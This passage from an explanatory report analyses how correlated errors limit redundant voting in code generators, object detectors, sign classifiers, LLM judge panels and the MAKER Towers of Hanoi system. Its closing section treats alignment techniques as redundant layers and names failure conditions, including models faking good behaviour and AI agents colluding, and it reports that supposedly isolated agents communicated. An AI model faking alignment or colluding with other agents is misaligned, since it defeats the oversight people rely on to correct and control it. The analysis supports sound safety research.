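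GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, higher than the 0.97 of the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini. Hatton's case for voting assumed that a better single program would be hard to get, but here a developer could get one by choosing a better model. The study did not include the largest frontier models, and contest problems are much smaller than most safety software, so the exact figures may not apply more widely.

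### Voting on objects in a camera image

Object detectors for vehicles make far more errors than an accepted launch-interceptor program, so it is easier to measure how many they share. A detector takes an image and draws a labelled box around each car, pedestrian or other object it finds. Before several detectors can vote, the system has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, grouped boxes that had the same label and overlapped enough, meaning that the area they shared was at least half of the total area they covered. They then compared three rules:

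- The affirmative rule keeps a box if any detector drew it, which makes it a 1ooN vote.
- The consensus rule keeps a box if at least half of the detectors drew it.
- The unanimous rule keeps a box only if all N detectors drew it (NooN).

As with the pressure sensors, requiring more detectors to agree removes false boxes that might make a car brake unnecessarily, but it also discards real objects that only some detectors found.

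Nagao and Machida tested seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. To measure shared errors without choosing a voting rule, they counted missed objects and false boxes in each image. Cov_OD is the average share of items that at least one detector handled correctly, and Cer_OD is the average share that all of them handled correctly. For example, if two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. They argue that the reliability of any vote must lie between these two values.

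These measures also show how far two detectors' errors are from independent. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, two versions of one family of detectors, were both wrong on 15.6% of items, and at least one was wrong on 25.0%. Their average error rate was therefore 20.3%, and independent errors would have coincided on about 4% of items. When one detector was wrong, the other was also wrong roughly three quarters of the time. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, had nearly the same average error rate but were both wrong on only 7.1% of items, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about a third of the time. Different designs help, but even this pair's errors coincided nearly twice as often as independent errors would.

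The gains from voting were small. Nagao and Machida scored the final boxes by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more real objects and adds fewer false ones, up to a maximum of 1. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Among the 35 groups of three detectors, the best score was 0.571 under the consensus rule, which is lower than RetinaNet's, and 0.593 under the affirmative rule, which is slightly higher.

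One group of four detectors scored 0.609 under the consensus rule, but the rule required only two of the four votes to keep a box. Adding a fifth detector raised the requirement to three votes, and the score dropped to 0.559. The improvement with four detectors may therefore come as much from the lower threshold as from the extra detector.

Using one detector with five cameras spaced across the front of the car lowered the consensus score from 0.522 to 0.374, even though at least one view was right for 90% of items. Nagao and Machida judged every box against the centre camera's image, and objects appear in slightly different places in the other cameras' images. Von Neumann's formula required the voter's inputs to agree when nothing had failed, but the boxes from different cameras differed even then.

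### Voting on traffic signs

Traffic sign readings are simpler to vote on, because each model gives one label. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) used three image classifiers as channels, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same German traffic signs. They also rated the danger of each possible confusion. Reading a limit of 30 km/h as 80 km/h is a severe error, whereas confusing two warning signs for pedestrians is harmless.

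Besides a majority vote, they tried soft voting, which adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each label. In the weighted version, models whose errors on a separate set of images were rarer and less dangerous get more weight. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.57, which would let it decide every case alone if the models voted only with labels. With probabilities, the other two models can outweigh it when its confidence is low. The results on about 6,300 images were as follows:

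| System | Correct | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Soft vote | 98.32% | 14 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best model, possibly in part because the system used the label from AlexNet, the weakest model, whenever all three disagreed. The weighted soft vote avoided six severe errors on the first split of the images but only two on a second random split (14 against 16), so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

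Gao and colleagues then altered the images slightly to mislead the models. Under the stronger of two methods, at its lower setting, accuracy fell to between 47% and 57% for the single models and was only 62% with either the majority or the weighted soft vote. The votes' gain was about five percentage points over the best single model, but it looks like 15 in the paper because Gao and colleagues compared the votes with AlexNet. The two voting rules differed much more in severe errors. The majority vote made 338, nearly three times EfficientNetB0's 118, while the weighted soft vote made 48.

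### International guidance on diverse AI channels

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC have issued a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on safety functions that use AI. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), dates the report to 8 January 2024 and lists it as current. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the full text in an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

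Redundancy is one of several options in the guidance. A designer can also add a conventional back-up that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, or restrict the AI's output to a range known to be safe. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a set of slides on the report, reserves redundant models with a voter for cases where neither alternative is available. That order makes sense given the results above, because a simple back-up does not depend on several trained models making different mistakes.

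Where designers do use redundant models, the guidance recommends combining redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely. Different teams can build the models, using different training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware or kinds of AI. The guidance gives no equivalent of the beta factor for estimating how much independence these measures add. The detector and program experiments suggest that this varies greatly, and that changing the model usually adds more independence than changing the programming language.

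If a safety case relies on redundant neural networks, the guidance calls for testing and simulation to demonstrate "the absence of common cause failures" between them. Simulation can reveal shared failures, as it did for the detectors, but demonstrating their absence is much harder because Butler and Finelli's calculation applies to neural networks as well as to ordinary programs. If a million simulated cases produced no coincident failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95% confidence. Even that bound would hold only if the simulated cases resembled those the vehicle or plant would meet.

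## Language models voting on answers

Developers can ask several language models the same question and take the most common answer. They often use this method for grading, with several models, called judges, assessing another model's work. They hope that judges from different companies will make different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Every pair already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer. On 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, the models' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

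### The effective number of votes

The correlation φ (phi) measures how far two judges' errors coincide. If one judge errs on a share a of the items, the other on a share b, and both on a share c, then

φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors coincide as often as independence predicts, and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. Kohli's 36 pairs of judges had an average φ of 0.391. Two judges that each err on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% if their errors were independent. With a φ of 0.391, they are both wrong on about 19%, so when one errs, the other errs 59% of the time.

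Kohli converted φ into an effective number of votes, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published for surveys. If k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For the nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, much as a beta factor limits the gain from extra sensors to 1/β.

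Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses to a request. The last column below shows how a panel would do if its judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel correct | Best single judge | Independent panel (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
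| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items. The vote added 4.5 percentage points to this, but would have added 26.5 if the judges' errors had been independent. That is a redundancy effectiveness of about 0.17, lower than the 0.43 that Nogueira and colleagues measured for groups of three generated programs. Comparing the vote with the best judge is unnecessarily harsh, because the best judge can be identified only once the right answers are known. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A user with no labelled examples could easily have picked a judge that was less accurate than the panel.

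Unanimous votes were less reliable than they would have been if the nine judges had voted independently. The judges all agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% under independent voting. One cause was a shared bias towards answering "contradiction". That label made up half of the wrong answers on items that every judge missed, although it was correct for only a sixth of all items.

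Kohli's attempts to make the judges more independent mostly failed. Pairs of judges from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's MNLI score by only 0.2 points.

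### Whether ambiguous labels explain the result

Many of the MNLI items have no clear answer. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 items. If 50 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges that all give the second label count as making nine shared errors, even though that label is defensible.

On the 179 clearer items, the effective number of votes rose to 2.67, so ambiguity seems to explain some of the correlation, but not most of it. RewardBench has a definite right answer for each item, yet its figure was the lowest of the four. This is good but not conclusive evidence that ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the judges made few errors on RewardBench and even a small number of wrong reference labels would noticeably inflate φ. All nine judges also shared a real bias toward whichever response came first.

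Another possible explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, which also made human-written programs fail together. Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of difficulty and found that difficulty explained 13% to 34% of the shortfall from independence, depending on the collection. But the levels measured how much people disagreed. Items that people find easy may still be hard for language models, so the true share is probably larger.

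Kohli also estimated that a panel of people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, and concluded that the problem is specific to language models. This comparison is weak because Kohli drew ten of the hundred human labels at random for each item, rather than following the same people from item to item. This removes any tendency of particular people to share mistakes. The same hundred people also defined the right answers, which favours the human panel.

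### Choosing the same wrong answer

When a question has several wrong answers, a vote can still pick the right one despite many errors if the errors are spread across different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, two models that both erred agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

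Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even people answering independently would agree on wrong answers more often than chance. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be an artefact of wrong reference answers, because good models that give the right answer will be marked wrong together. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in generated code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less. However, they measured how often failures coincided at all, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

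Kohli's judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, but nothing in Kim and colleagues' results suggests that newer panels will be more independent. In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

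Defective questions caused a few of these shared errors. Among the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models did not receive, and one had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)". But the vote was wrong on about 48 questions, so defects in the hardest ten cannot explain most of its errors.

Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote beat 11 of its 15 members and was about ten points more accurate than their average. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the researchers also put too much weight on their finding that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They treat this figure as if the group could answer nearly every question and the vote did not select the correct answers.

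### Panels that beat their best member

A panel can have few effective votes and still outperform every member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked labels for an online shop with 21 judges, formed from seven models with three prompts each. Each judge decided whether a product description supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, which gives only about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the panel was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one.

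The panel's advantage is probably real, but smaller than three points. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original computer-generated label because the panel agreed with it, so the panel was counted as right by definition. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found that 3% were wrong. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge would overtake the panel only if it were right on at least half of the cases in which the panel had endorsed a wrong label, which is possible but unlikely.

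The effective number of votes is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a vote will be. A majority vote fails only on items where most votes are wrong, and φ, an average over pairs of judges, does not measure how many such items there are. The effective number is more useful for judging whether extra members are worth paying for. In the shop panel, three different models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

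Choosing members for both accuracy and diversity also helps, but only a little. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, built panels from 12 models to answer medical exam questions they had converted to true-or-false form. Their method starts with the most accurate model and keeps adding whichever one supplies the most new information about the right answer. Its best panel of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Weighting diversity too heavily brought in weak models and gave an error rate of about 17.3%.

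Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how low the error rate could go with unlimited models. In their theory, each model has a hidden score on every question, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and it errs when the score is too low. More models average out the individual parts but leave the shared part untouched. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate cannot fall below

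Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with the average ρ of 0.55 found on the medical questions, the floor is about 13%. (The correlation ρ between hidden scores is not the same quantity as φ.)

Similar models can also outvote a better one just by outnumbering it. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family, and estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On one test, an ordinary accuracy-weighted vote scored 64.0%, slightly below the best model's 64.3%. A method that considered how many families supported each answer scored 66.5%, but it had to be trained on questions with known answers.

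### A million steps without an error

One of the most impressive successes of voting used only one model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system had to get every one right.

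MAKER gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The call received the current position, the previous move and the rules, and returned the next move and the resulting position. A language model's output is partly random, so repeated calls with the same prompt can produce different answers. MAKER kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call first-to-ahead-by-k.

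Suppose that each sample is right with probability p and that there is only one wrong alternative. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, close to what the researchers observed, a single sample per move would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of two votes would give a 35% chance, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. If the error rate were 1 in 100, a lead of three would succeed about a third of the time and a lead of four 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without a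 mistake.

The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent across samples. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check shows that most errors do not repeat but could easily miss a few difficult moves.

In the full run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In two published wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move. But the two answers gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as votes for different answers.

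Before voting, MAKER also discarded any response that was too long or did not follow the required format, and drew another instead of trying to repair it. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (fragments of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model had started reasoning in circles. These responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The main danger was that they clustered on the same moves. When the researchers kept long and badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those responses removed much of the excess.

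MAKER succeeded where Kohli's panel failed because its errors were mostly random slips. The prompt gave a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. The model only had to apply this strategy to the current position, and it nearly always did so correctly. Taking more samples can remove occasional slips, but not an error that the model makes consistently. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some move, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of getting that move right to 23%. One such move, or a mistake in the strategy itself, would probably have ruined the whole solution.

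### Alignment techniques as redundant layers

Developers may also combine several alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems behave as intended), hoping that if one fails, another will still prevent harm. This is a 1ooN arrangement in the notation used for sensors, and its benefit again depends on how often the techniques fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques:

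- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings instead.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
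- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

For each technique, they asked which of seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
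| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow harmful task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
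| Good behaviour in training carries over in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only the last weakness. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

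Unlike pressure sensors, AI systems can collude if they have a way to communicate. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, so designers need to check that channels are separate.

The table is based on argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to faked good behaviour or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. The table also does not estimate how likely any condition is, or how often it would defeat two techniques at once. A shared weakness need not cause many joint failures, as the cosine mistake in Knight and Leveson's programs showed.
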